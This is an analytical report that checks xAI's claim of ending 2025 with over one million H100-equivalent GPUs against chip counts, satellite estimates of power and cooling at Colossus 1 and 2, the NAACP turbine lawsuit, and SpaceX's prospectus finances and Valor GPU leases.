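The sites probably passed one million H100 equivalents well before 15 June. After the second cluster, they needed another 168,000 equivalents, or about 66,000 GB300s. That is less than a third of the 220,000 GPUs in the third stage, which xAI is unlikely to have switched on in a single day.

By the same arithmetic, xAI was well short of one million H100 equivalents in December. Colossus 1 had 276,000, so Colossus 2 had to supply the other 724,000. At 2.53 equivalents per GPU, that would have taken about 286,000 Blackwell GPUs, and xAI had 110,000 running there. With the whole second cluster running, it would still have had only 220,000.

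### Ways to reach a million

xAI may have counted differently. The table applies the most obvious alternatives to the same inventory of chips.

| Method of counting | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| FP8, chips running at both sites | 0.55 million |
| The same, plus Tesla's Cortex cluster | 0.62 million |
| FP8, plus the whole second cluster at Colossus 2 | 0.83 million |
| FP4 for Blackwell chips, running chips only | 0.91 million |
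| FP8, with all three stages of Colossus 2 | 1.39 million |
| FP4 for Blackwell chips, plus the second cluster | 1.46 to 1.74 million |
| FP8, with the 550,000 GPUs Musk announced for Colossus 2 | 1.67 million |

Blackwell's speed advantage over the H100 is largest in FP4. Nvidia rates a GPU in a GB200 system at about 10,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, twice its FP8 speed, and one in a GB300 system at about 15,000 trillion. The H100 cannot calculate in FP4, so the comparison has to use its FP8 speed. Each GB200 GPU then counts as 5.05 H100s and each GB300 GPU as 7.58.

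FP8 is the fairer basis for comparing chips used in training, and Musk wrote in July 2025 that the chips at both sites were for training, while cloud providers handled the work of answering users. A GB200 processes more 4-bit numbers per second than an H100 processes 8-bit ones, but 4-bit numbers are less precise, and precision matters more in training. Comparing each chip at its fastest can still be defended, since developers do use 4-bit numbers to serve finished models to users.

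FP4 alone does not bring the total to one million. The 140,000 Blackwell GPUs that were running would count as 707,000 H100 equivalents, and adding the 200,000 Hopper chips makes 907,000. Mistakenly dividing Blackwell's published FP8 speed with sparsity by the H100's speed without it would give the same total, because that also doubles the ratio. Switching from FP8 to 16-bit numbers would not raise the total, because it halves the speed of both chips and leaves the ratio at 2.53.

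Under Epoch AI's method, adding the second cluster in FP8 brings the total to 832,000 H100 equivalents, still short of a million. The total is the same whether the cluster was running on 31 December or only in the building, so the uncertainty over its starting date cannot make the claim correct.

The two adjustments together raise the count to 1.46 million if the GB300 is given the GB200's FP4 speed, and to 1.74 million if it is given its own, higher speed. Starting from 907,000, xAI would have needed to add only 12,000 to 18,000 GB300s, at most a sixth of the cluster, to reach a million. If it counted in FP4 and had switched on that many, it could have considered "over one million" accurate.

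The claim is harder to reconcile with a count of delivered chips in FP8. To reach one million, xAI would have needed 286,000 Blackwell GPUs on hand for Colossus 2, enough for both clusters plus 66,000 for the third stage. Where Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes that chips go into operation about three months after they are sold. On that assumption, xAI would have received the second cluster around the end of 2025 and most of the third stage only in 2026, so the total would again be about 832,000 H100 equivalents. Earlier deliveries could have brought it to one million, but tens of thousands of expensive chips would then have sat in storage for months.

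Including chips on order brings the total well above one million H100 equivalents. In the same July 2025 post, Musk described a "first batch" of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s for Colossus 2, which he expected to start going online within weeks. Together with Colossus 1, they make 1.67 million equivalents in FP8. The three stages in the prospectus, with 440,000 GPUs, make 1.39 million. But readers would have had no reason to think "ending the year with" included chips that a supplier had yet to ship.

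xAI's announcement mentions "supercomputers at Colossus I and II" and, in the same sentence, says xAI was "ending the year with" a million H100 equivalents. As worded, this figure could cover the whole company, including other sites and rented computing capacity. Most readers took it to describe the two Colossus sites, which is the more natural reading.

Other sites would have had to be very large to make up the difference. The biggest related cluster with a published figure, Cortex, has about 66,000 H100 equivalents and belongs to Tesla rather than xAI. Including it brings the total to 620,000. xAI also used cloud providers to run Grok for its users, but has not said how much capacity it rented. Without Cortex, xAI would have needed about 446,000 equivalents from these providers to reach a million in FP8, nearly as much as the largest data center in Epoch AI's records had at the time. It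 would have needed less if it also counted its own chips more generously.

xAI could also have used measured speed instead of Nvidia's specifications. Engineers can time the same training job on H100s and on GB200s, and because of the faster connections between GPUs the result may well exceed 2.53. With only the running chips, each Blackwell GPU would have had to do the work of 5.7 H100s to bring the total to a million. With the second cluster included, 3.2 would be enough. The first ratio is very high for training, while the second is within the range that a favorable test might produce. xAI has not published such a test for these sites.

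### Which readings remain possible

The evidence indicates that xAI had far fewer than a million H100 equivalents operating at Colossus 1 and 2, measured in the format used for training, which contradicts the simplest reading of the January sentence. For that reading to be correct, either SpaceX's later filing would have to omit well over 100,000 GPUs that were already running, or Epoch AI would have to have misdated both the second cluster and part of the third stage. Neither is likely, because SpaceX had every reason to present its AI business as large, and satellite images from January show a site still under construction.

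Two other readings fit the evidence better. The first converts the chips using FP4 speed, a figure chip companies like to advertise, and counts at least a small part of the second cluster. It requires no hidden chips. The second uses a measured ratio above 3.2 and counts the whole second cluster as installed. In either case, xAI would have had to count GB300s in the second cluster that may not have been running yet.

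The figure could also count chips on order, but that reading strains the wording. It also gives a total so large that "over one million" would have been a modest claim for a company describing its "decisive compute advantage". The same objection applies, more weakly, to counting the complete second cluster in FP4.

SpaceX's prospectus gives most of the missing chip count but none of xAI's ratios for converting chips to H100 equivalents. It reports processors and megawatts, and its account of the Colossus sites does not repeat the figure of one million. The omission proves little, since companies often leave marketing figures out of legal documents, but it means that xAI states the figure only in the January announcement.

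### From hundreds of thousands of GPUs to a planned 1.44 million

Since January 2026, xAI's capacity has grown well past the disputed one million H100 equivalents. In late September, Musk published a new schedule for Colossus 2 that called for about 1.21 million of Nvidia's newest GPUs at the site by the end of the year, according to *马斯克拼了！狂堆121万颗英伟达最新GPU* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina. The 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 bring the planned total to 1.44 million.

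These are physical chips. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that 660,000 of them were still to come. Subtracting those from 1.21 million leaves about 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 in September, the size of the "first batch" that Musk announced in July 2025. He said then that the batch would start going online within weeks. It was completed some time between June and September 2026.

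The figures are also all multiples of 110,000. The first two clusters had 110,000 GPUs each, and the third stage was twice that size. The 550,000 GPUs of September are five times 110,000, the planned addition is six times, and the year-end target is eleven times. xAI apparently builds Colossus 2 in standard blocks, so Musk's numbers and those in SpaceX's filing very probably both refer to single GPUs. When xAI made its claim, one block was running and the second was in progress.

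In September, the chips at the two sites equaled about 1.67 million H100s in FP8. If xAI meets the target and all the new GPUs are Blackwell, the total will be about 3.3 million at the end of 2026. Of the 1.44 million GPUs, 1.24 million would then be Blackwell, and the Hopper chips Colossus started with would supply only 6% of the capacity.

xAI may not meet the schedule. In August, before Musk published the schedule, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.82 million H100 equivalents in February 2027. That corresponds to about 720,000 Blackwell GPUs. Musk's target is two-thirds higher and two months earlier. To meet it, xAI would also have to install more GPUs in about three months than it had installed at Colossus 2 in the previous year. Morales added that the company was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online, so some of the chips could again be installed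 before xAI can run them.

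## Checking the count against power and cooling

In January 2026, Colossus 2 had enough cooling and electricity to run at most about 160,000 Blackwell GPUs. It would have needed about 286,000 to bring xAI's total to a million H100 equivalents in FP8. An outsider can work out the 160,000 figure without knowing how many chips xAI had bought, because satellites can photograph the outdoor cooling units and gas turbines.

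Cooling matters as much as electricity because a GPU turns nearly all the power it draws into heat. If the cooling equipment can't carry that heat out of the building, the chips slow down to prevent damage and eventually switch off. xAI can run only as many of its installed chips as it can both power and cool.

### From photographs to megawatts

A data center's "power" can mean several things. Server power is what the servers draw, including their GPUs. IT power also includes the site's other computing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates it at 1.14 times server power. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To estimate it, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 at the sites of the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better information.

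When Epoch AI knows which chips a site has, it multiplies their number by the server power per chip and by 1.14. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calls this the more reliable method. When the chips are unknown, it starts from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit by finding rectangular boxes with fans on top and counting the fans, which requires images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. It then converts the fan count into megawatts using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimated 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity implied by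 the water flow listed in a permit.

Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 on 8 September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported 119 chillers on 22 August, also for roughly 200 megawatts.

Gas turbines are easier to convert because each model has a rated output. In March 2026, for example, Mississippi's environmental regulator permitted 41 permanent turbines near Colossus 2. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, lists 17 turbines of 16.5 megawatts, 16 of 35 and 8 of 50, which add up to about 1,240 megawatts.

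The largest source of error is the cooling model. The heat a chiller removes depends on how hard its fans run, so Epoch AI warns that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double its estimate. But in practice its results have been between 77% and 118% of the available reference values. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which uses Colossus as a case study, notes that there was no public baseline assessment of what satellite images can show.

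There are gaps between images, and an ordinary photograph shows that a machine is there but not whether it is running. Thermal images from drones can help show which machines are running.

xAI ran its temporary turbines without air permits, so there was no permit application to check the number of turbines against, and counts differed. Opponents who sued in April 2026 believed there were 33, but according to Cleanview, the regulator later confirmed that there had been 46.

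### Power per GPU

The SpaceX prospectus gives power figures for three clusters, from which the power per processor follows:

| Cluster | Processors | "Compute power" | Power per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster, Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 1.3 kW |
| First cluster, Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 1.9 kW |
| Second cluster, Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2.0 kW |

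We can use the first row to work out what SpaceX means by "compute power", because an H100 is unambiguously one GPU. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 0.7 kilowatts, and the remaining 0.6 of the row's 1.3 kilowatts per GPU is a plausible share for the rest of the server. "Compute power" therefore appears to mean server power, as Epoch AI also concludes.

The comparison with the H100 confirms that each GB200 in SpaceX's count is a single GPU. If each were two GPUs, a Blackwell GPU and its share of the server would draw 0.95 kilowatts, less than an H100, although Blackwell chips use considerably more power. Nvidia rates the two-GPU superchip at up to 2.7 kilowatts, so 110,000 of them could draw 297 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers. That is more than the 210 megawatts SpaceX reports for everything.

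At 1.9 kilowatts each, the 286,000 Blackwell GPUs needed to reach one million H100 equivalents would draw about 545 megawatts. The next table compares that with the stages of Colossus 2. The IT power for the three actual stages is Epoch AI's estimate, and facility power is IT power multiplied by Epoch's default of 1.4.

| GPUs running at Colossus 2 | Server power | IT power | Facility power | Epoch AI's date |
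|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW | 19 October 2025 to 13 January 2026 |
| 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW | 6 April 2026 |
| 286,000 (needed for a million) | 545 MW | 620 MW | 870 MW | between April and June 2026 |
| 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 15 June 2026 |

Epoch AI calculates its IT power figures by multiplying SpaceX's server power by 1.14, so they don't independently confirm SpaceX's numbers. The independent evidence comes from the equipment outside the buildings.

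### What Colossus 2 could run in January

Epoch AI estimated that in mid-January the site had enough cooling capacity to remove about 350 megawatts of heat. For the same week, it put IT power, which is what the computers draw, at 239 megawatts. The two figures are compatible. A site needs more cooling capacity than IT power because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, and it makes sense to install coolers before the chips that will need them.

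Cooling capacity therefore sets an upper limit on the number of GPUs xAI could have run. If all 350 megawatts had served the computers, the limit would have been about 160,000 GPUs, which is the whole first cluster and up to 50,000 GPUs of the second.

The electricity supply suggests a similar limit. Cleanview counts 27 turbines powering Colossus 2 in late 2025, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. Dividing by 1.4 leaves about 354 megawatts for IT equipment, again enough for roughly 160,000 GPUs. The site also had large batteries, but these only store electricity from the turbines.

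With 160,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2 and everything at Colossus 1 running, xAI would have had about 680,000 H100 equivalents in FP8. The actual number on 31 December was probably lower, since xAI was still adding equipment in January.

A million H100 equivalents in FP8 would require a cooling capacity at least 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate. That is just within the theoretical range of error but far outside the errors Epoch AI has seen in practice. The turbine count would also have to be badly wrong. If observers missed as large a share of the turbines in late 2025 as they did in April 2026, the true power capacity was about 690 megawatts, still well below the 870 megawatts the whole facility would have needed.

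The power and cooling limits do not rule out a count in FP4. In FP4, xAI needed only 12,000 to 18,000 GB300s from the second cluster to pass a million H100 equivalents. These would have raised IT power from 239 megawatts to at most 280, which the site could have powered and cooled. The chiller and turbine capacity does not show whether xAI had switched the GB300s on by New Year.

### The gigawatt claim

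On 17 January 2026, eleven days after the funding announcement, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI replied on 19 January that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a Tom's Hardware article also carried by 3DTested (2026), covers the exchange but includes no reply from Musk or xAI.

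The gigawatt fits xAI's plans for the site. In July 2025, Musk announced a first batch of 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2, which would draw about 1,050 megawatts at 1.9 kilowatts each. In January 2026, however, total facility power, the broadest measure, was only about 335 megawatts by Epoch AI's figures. If xAI had used all its cooling for computers, total facility power would have been about 490 megawatts.

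Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Its revised date of May held up better, since its later figures imply 686 megawatts on 6 April and 1,324 on 15 June. Musk had promised 1.5 gigawatts for April, when the site had less than half of that. Epoch AI's latest projection is that the site will reach 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027.

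SpaceX repeated the claim in its prospectus, calling xAI the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The prospectus's glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" as covering facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a site designed for a gigawatt qualifies even if it uses a third of that. Musk gave no such definition in his post, and he said the cluster was already operational.

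The prospectus also lists approximately 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and 2 combined. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) put what it called nameplate compute at 400 megawatts in mid-2025, 1 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. The prospectus figure therefore most likely describes both sites at the end of March, so it does not confirm what Musk said in January.

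Even for that date, the figure is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 830 megawatts of IT power, made up of 340 at Colossus 1 and, in early April, 490 at Colossus 2. Part of the gap comes from Colossus 1, which must account for all 400 megawatts of mid-2025 because Colossus 2 was not yet running. SpaceX may also have included chips it had installed but not switched on, since "nameplate" normally refers to rated capacity rather than actual use.

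### Gas turbines in Mississippi

xAI generates its own electricity for Colossus 2 because the local grid could not deliver enough of it in time. As of May 2026, the site had no utility power at all, according to Cleanview. The turbines stand on the grounds of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and power lines carry the electricity across the state line to the data center in Memphis. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

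Most of the turbines are mounted on trailers, and Mississippi's regulator treated them as portable equipment, which can run for up to a year without an air permit. xAI could therefore add turbines as it added chips, without waiting for a permit. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines, with about 1,300 megawatts of capacity, in images from mid-May. By July there were 69, with about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*. The May capacity was close to the 1,324 megawatts that Colossus 2 would have needed at full load in June, so the turbines could roughly meet demand, with little spare capacity.

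Power is less of a concern at Colossus 1. It has about 300 megawatts from the grid and 198 from turbines, which together slightly exceed the 476 megawatts that Epoch AI's figures imply the whole facility needs.

### The lawsuit and the permits

On 14 April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company had been installing and operating turbines in Southaven without the required permits since 1 August 2025. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, the environmental groups representing the NAACP, argue that a turbine on a trailer is still a stationary source of pollution under federal law because it cannot move itself. The plant is half a mile from homes, and the plaintiffs say its first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

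The NAACP wants the court to fine xAI, require better pollution controls and stop the unpermitted turbines. The fines alone would not threaten the computing capacity. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* reports a maximum fine of $124,400 per day of violation. If the court treated the plant as a single violation, xAI would owe at most about $45 million a year, compared with the $12.7 billion of capital expenditure in SpaceX's AI segment in 2025.

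A shutdown order would be far more serious. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before a trial, and xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would endanger national security.

Since then two rulings have gone against xAI. On 20 October Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. This weakens the argument that the turbines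 are exempt because they sit on trailers, but the judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

As of 22 November, Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, listed no later ruling, and there is no report of a decision on the injunction. xAI has also taken the dispute to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where it argued that the military relies on Grok.

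In January 2026, Colossus 2 supplied about half of xAI's 554,000 H100 equivalents in Memphis. By June it supplied 80% of a much larger total, and its entire share depended on the Southaven turbines. If the court had shut down the turbines in June, xAI would have had little more than the 276,000 equivalents at Colossus 1, the same number as in July 2025.

The 41 permanent generators should eventually reduce this risk, but xAI had not installed any of them as of mid-May 2026, according to Cleanview. The state's exemption for mobile turbines lasts one year, so any that had been running since August 2025 would have lost it in August 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center has also appealed the permit for the permanent plant. Even if the permit survives, the plant's 1,240 megawatts would fall slightly short of the site's full load as of June 2026, so xAI would still need some of the mobile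 turbines, a grid connection or more generators.

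## Comparing the compute with what xAI spent

By the end of 2025 xAI had spent enough to pay for the roughly 554,000 H100 equivalents then running in Memphis. It had probably also received much of the second cluster at Colossus 2, some of it on credit. One million equivalents in FP8 would have cost about $33 billion at the price Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, and xAI had most likely spent less than that. Spending is a less precise check than power and cooling because xAI does not publish what it pays for its chips.

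### The AI segment's accounts

SpaceX reports xAI's finances as part of its AI segment, which also includes X. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the SpaceX prospectus.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Revenue | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Operating loss | 4.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Depreciation and amortization | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
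| Adjusted profit or loss | +1.2 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company uses it. The adjusted figure leaves out depreciation, stock-based pay, restructuring costs and write-offs, so it is closer to the cash the business makes or loses before it buys any equipment.

The segment includes X, so its revenue and losses are a poor guide to xAI's own business. Nearly all of its revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X. In 2025, advertising brought in $1.8 billion of the $3.2 billion total, and the rest included X subscriptions and data licenses as well as Grok. Most of the 2023 loss was a $3.8 billion write-off of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network. Capital expenditure is less distorted, because X probably accounts for only a small share of the later billions. The whole segment spent only $463 million in 2023, before Colossus existed.

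Computing costs explain most of the increase in the segment's loss in 2025. Its research and development expense rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion. Higher GPU depreciation accounted for $1.7 billion of the increase, and cloud services and other infrastructure for another $1.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, GPU depreciation was $908 million higher than a year earlier. At an annual rate, that increase is $3.6 billion, which is more than the segment's 2025 revenue.

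### What a million equivalents would cost

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2's first cluster at $9.1 billion. The cluster supplies 278,000 H100 equivalents, so each one cost about $33,000. The later stages have nearly the same cost per equivalent, with $18.6 billion for 556,000 equivalents in April 2026 and $35.8 billion for 1.11 million in June.

At $33,000 each, the 554,000 H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 would have cost about $18 billion. The AI segment's capital expenditure from 2023 to 2025 was $18.8 billion, enough for about 575,000, which is within 4% of the count based on chips and satellite images. A million would have cost about $14 billion more than the segment spent.

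The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI's cost figures for every stage of Colossus 2 come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, which suggests that Epoch AI multiplies the site's power by a standard cost. xAI may have paid more or less. Capital expenditure also measures cash paid during the year, and a company can receive chips before it pays for them.

### Unpaid bills and leased chips

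By the end of 2025, SpaceX's property and equipment had cost $55.3 billion before depreciation, $26.6 billion more than a year earlier. The company reported only $20.7 billion of capital expenditure for the year, so it recorded about $5.9 billion of assets without a matching payment. Servers and networking equipment grew the most, from $6.9 billion to $22.7 billion.

Suppliers had probably delivered much of this equipment on credit. SpaceX's short-term liabilities rose by $9.6 billion in 2025. Debt, accrued expenses and advance payments from customers account for about $3.6 billion of the increase. The remaining amount, around $6 billion, was most likely unpaid bills.

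xAI's capital expenditure probably includes most of the chips it leases from Valor, even though Valor financed them. The AI segment's cash from new borrowing rose by $16.1 billion in 2025, and ordinary loans account for only $11.0 billion of that. The other $5.1 billion is about what the first Valor lease would have brought in. xAI appears to have received this money and paid for the chips itself, which would make them part of its capital expenditure. If Valor paid the supplier directly for some of the chips, those would be among the $5.9 billion of assets without a matching payment.

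Adding the whole $5.9 billion to capital expenditure should therefore cover both unpaid and leased chips. It raises the total to $24.7 billion, enough for about 755,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate is generous, because some of the $5.9 billion may belong to SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

### Hopper prices and cheap buildings

Epoch AI's price applies to the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, but 200,000 of xAI's GPUs were older Hopper chips. If those cost much less than $33,000 each, xAI would have had more money left for Blackwell chips.

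The accounts suggest that xAI did not get its Hopper capacity cheaply. Its AI segment spent $8.7 billion on capital expenditure from the start of 2023 to 31 March 2025. By then all 200,000 Hopper chips were running, and contractors had only just begun clearing land at Colossus 2. That is about $43,000 per chip, including the building and power equipment, and each chip counts as one H100 equivalent. Some of the money probably went to X or to deposits on Blackwell chips, so the true figure may be closer to $33,000, which would still not be cheap.

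xAI's claim gets more support from its low construction costs. The prospectus says only that Colossus 2 cost "considerably" less per megawatt to build than industry benchmarks. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, the data firm PitchBook saw an earlier draft that put the cost of building the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the benchmark. SpaceX later deleted that figure.

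This figure cannot include the chips, because for the first cluster's 210 megawatts it comes to $567 million, or about $5,200 per GPU. Morningstar nevertheless compares it with Anthropic's $1.25 billion monthly rent and concludes that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first two clusters, including chips, at $18.6 billion. The rent would take about 15 months to match that, excluding running expenses.

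The figure may also exclude power generation. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that xAI plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years. Still, if Epoch AI assumed ordinary construction costs, building at a quarter of the benchmark would have cut the first cluster's cost by about $1.7 billion, from $9.1 billion to $7.4 billion, or from $83,000 to $67,000 per Blackwell GPU.

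The table applies these adjustments to xAI's spending up to the end of 2025.

| Assumptions | H100 equivalents the money could buy |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure only, $33,000 per equivalent | 575,000 |
| Adding $5.9 billion for unpaid and leased equipment | 755,000 |
| With that addition, and Hopper chips at $43,000 each | 690,000 |
| With both, and cheap construction at Colossus 2 | 800,000 |
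| With the addition and cheap construction, but Hopper chips at $33,000 | 880,000 |

In 2024, SpaceX also obtained $1.7 billion of assets through other leases, which it records separately. If all of those assets were chips for xAI, the most favorable estimate would rise to about 945,000 H100 equivalents, still slightly below a million.

Every row exceeds the 554,000 H100 equivalents that were running. The full second cluster would have brought the total to 832,000, so the middle rows are consistent with xAI having received part or most of it by New Year. The accounts therefore suggest that many of the GB300s were already in Memphis, but they cannot show whether xAI had switched them on.

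They also don't completely rule out a million. If Hopper chips cost $43,000 each, xAI would have had about $16 billion left for the 316,000 Blackwell GPUs needed to reach a million H100 equivalents. That is $51,000 per GPU, including its share of the building, which is 39% below Epoch AI's estimate. Supplier discounts could explain part of the gap. SpaceX received $1.2 billion more in product rebates in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which would be about 5% of the $24.7 billion if all of it related to xAI's equipment. But xAI had also spent some of its money on land and buildings for later stages, which added nothing to the December count.

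Rented cloud capacity never appears in capital expenditure, so xAI could have made up the missing 446,000 equivalents by renting. In 2025 the segment's costs for cloud computing and infrastructure rose by about $1.9 billion, or $4,200 for each of those equivalents. At that rate, a provider that had paid $33,000 per equivalent for the hardware would need eight years to recover its money. xAI might have rented a large amount of capacity just before the end of the year, but it probably did not rely on that much for long.

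### How the Valor leases work

Companies usually finance a factory or an aircraft by borrowing against it, and the Valor leases do the same for GPUs:

1. Investors buy stakes in a fund that Valor manages, and lenders add debt, which made up about two-thirds of the financing that Apollo announced.
2. The fund buys Nvidia systems and related equipment. In the first deal, which closed in November 2025, the seller was formally an xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, which transferred its equipment to Valor for cash.
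3. The subsidiary leases the same equipment back and uses it in xAI's data centers.
4. xAI pays rent. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments.
5. The fund repays its lenders from the rent, and its investors keep what is left.

SpaceX discloses three leases, which require payments of $7.0 billion, $6.6 billion and $6.6 billion. The total of $20.2 billion is slightly more than xAI raised in the Series E. By the end of April 2026, $2.8 billion of it had been paid.

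The first lease appears to last about five years, since SpaceX's repayment schedule for its debts at the end of 2025, which includes this lease, ends in 2030. By the end of 2025, xAI had paid $885 million and still owed $6.1 billion in rent, of which $4.5 billion was recorded as debt. The remaining $1.6 billion is in effect interest, at roughly 12% a year given the repayment schedule.

Valor formally owns the chips, but SpaceX accounts for the arrangement as a loan. Under American accounting rules, a company that sells an asset and leases it back can record a sale only if the buyer takes control of the asset. If the lease lasts for most of the asset's life, or the rent covers nearly all of its value, the seller has kept the benefits of ownership. Accountants call this a failed sale-leaseback because it doesn't qualify as a sale. The seller keeps the asset on its balance sheet, depreciates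 it, and records the buyer's cash as debt.

Those rules produce the $9.1 billion that remains when the $20 billion bridge loan is subtracted from SpaceX's total debt of $29.1 billion on 31 March 2026. The first two Valor leases make up $9.0 billion of it. (Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2's first cluster is also $9.1 billion, but only by coincidence.)

The accounting treatment also reflects who loses if the chips quickly become obsolete. Valor would own hardware of little value when the lease ends, but the rent would have covered what the hardware cost. On the first lease, xAI must pay $7.0 billion, and the original debt can't have exceeded $5.4 billion. xAI therefore bears most of the loss in resale value as long as it keeps paying. If xAI and its guarantor stopped paying, the fund would have to sell or re-lease used GPUs. The fund's investors, who include Nvidia, would normally take the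 first losses, followed by the lenders.

The leases also create a conflict of interest for Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor and sits on SpaceX's board, because higher rent benefits Valor's investors at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. The prospectus describes SpaceX's commercial agreements with Tesla as no less favorable than deals with unrelated companies, but it gives no such assurance about the Valor leases. However, the implied interest rate is close to the 12.5% that xAI paid on the notes it issued in June 2025, so the first lease does not look unusually expensive for a borrower with xAI's finances.

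### How long $20 billion lasts

A company that loses money has to fund both its equipment and its losses, so a simple measure of the AI segment's spending is capital expenditure plus the adjusted loss. Adding the operating loss instead would count the cost of the chips twice, because the operating loss includes depreciation.

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
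| Adjusted loss | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $14.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Monthly average | $1.16 billion | $2.78 billion |
| Time that $20 billion would last | 17 months | 7 months |

Morningstar also puts the segment's negative free cash flow for 2025 at $14 billion. SpaceX's interest expense, which came mostly from the debts of X and xAI, was $1.9 billion in 2025 and $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Including interest shortens the 17-month period to 15 months and the 7-month period slightly.

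Borrowing made the shareholders' money last longer, because xAI could spread the cost of chips that Valor financed over several years of rent. But about two-thirds of the $20 billion had arrived in 2025, and xAI had presumably spent some of that by January 2026.

At the rate xAI was spending in early 2026, even the full $20 billion would have run out around the beginning of August. xAI would have had to raise another large sum within months if SpaceX had not bought it. Two days after the takeover, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted xAI's heavy debts and scant revenue with SpaceX's multibillion-dollar business.

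SpaceX's public offering had a similar purpose. The company planned to sell $75 billion of stock in June 2026 and listed expanding its AI computing capacity first among the uses of the money. The $75 billion would have covered the AI segment's spending for 27 months at the first-quarter rate.

### Twitter's debt and the bridge loan

Most of xAI's debt at the end of 2025 was money Musk had borrowed to buy Twitter in 2022, rather than money borrowed for chips. xAI took on that debt when it acquired X.

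| Debt at the end of 2025 | Amount owed | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X term loan from 2022 | $6.5 billion | 12.4% |
| X term loan from 2025, which replaced short-term loans from the takeover | $6.0 billion | 9.8% |
| xAI fixed-rate loan, June 2025 | $1.0 billion | 11.9% |
| xAI floating-rate loan, June 2025 | $1.0 billion | 12.5% |
| xAI senior notes, June 2025 | $3.0 billion | 12.5% |

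The total was $17.5 billion, and X's loans made up 71% of it. At these rates, interest came to about $2 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI on 2 February put SpaceX in technical default on one of its credit agreements, which limited how much debt its subsidiaries could have. SpaceX had not borrowed anything under that agreement, and its banks waived the default a month later.

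In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term money. It used the loan to pay off all five debts in the table early. The contracts set early-repayment penalties of up to 7% of the amount owed, which would come to about $670 million if they applied in full.

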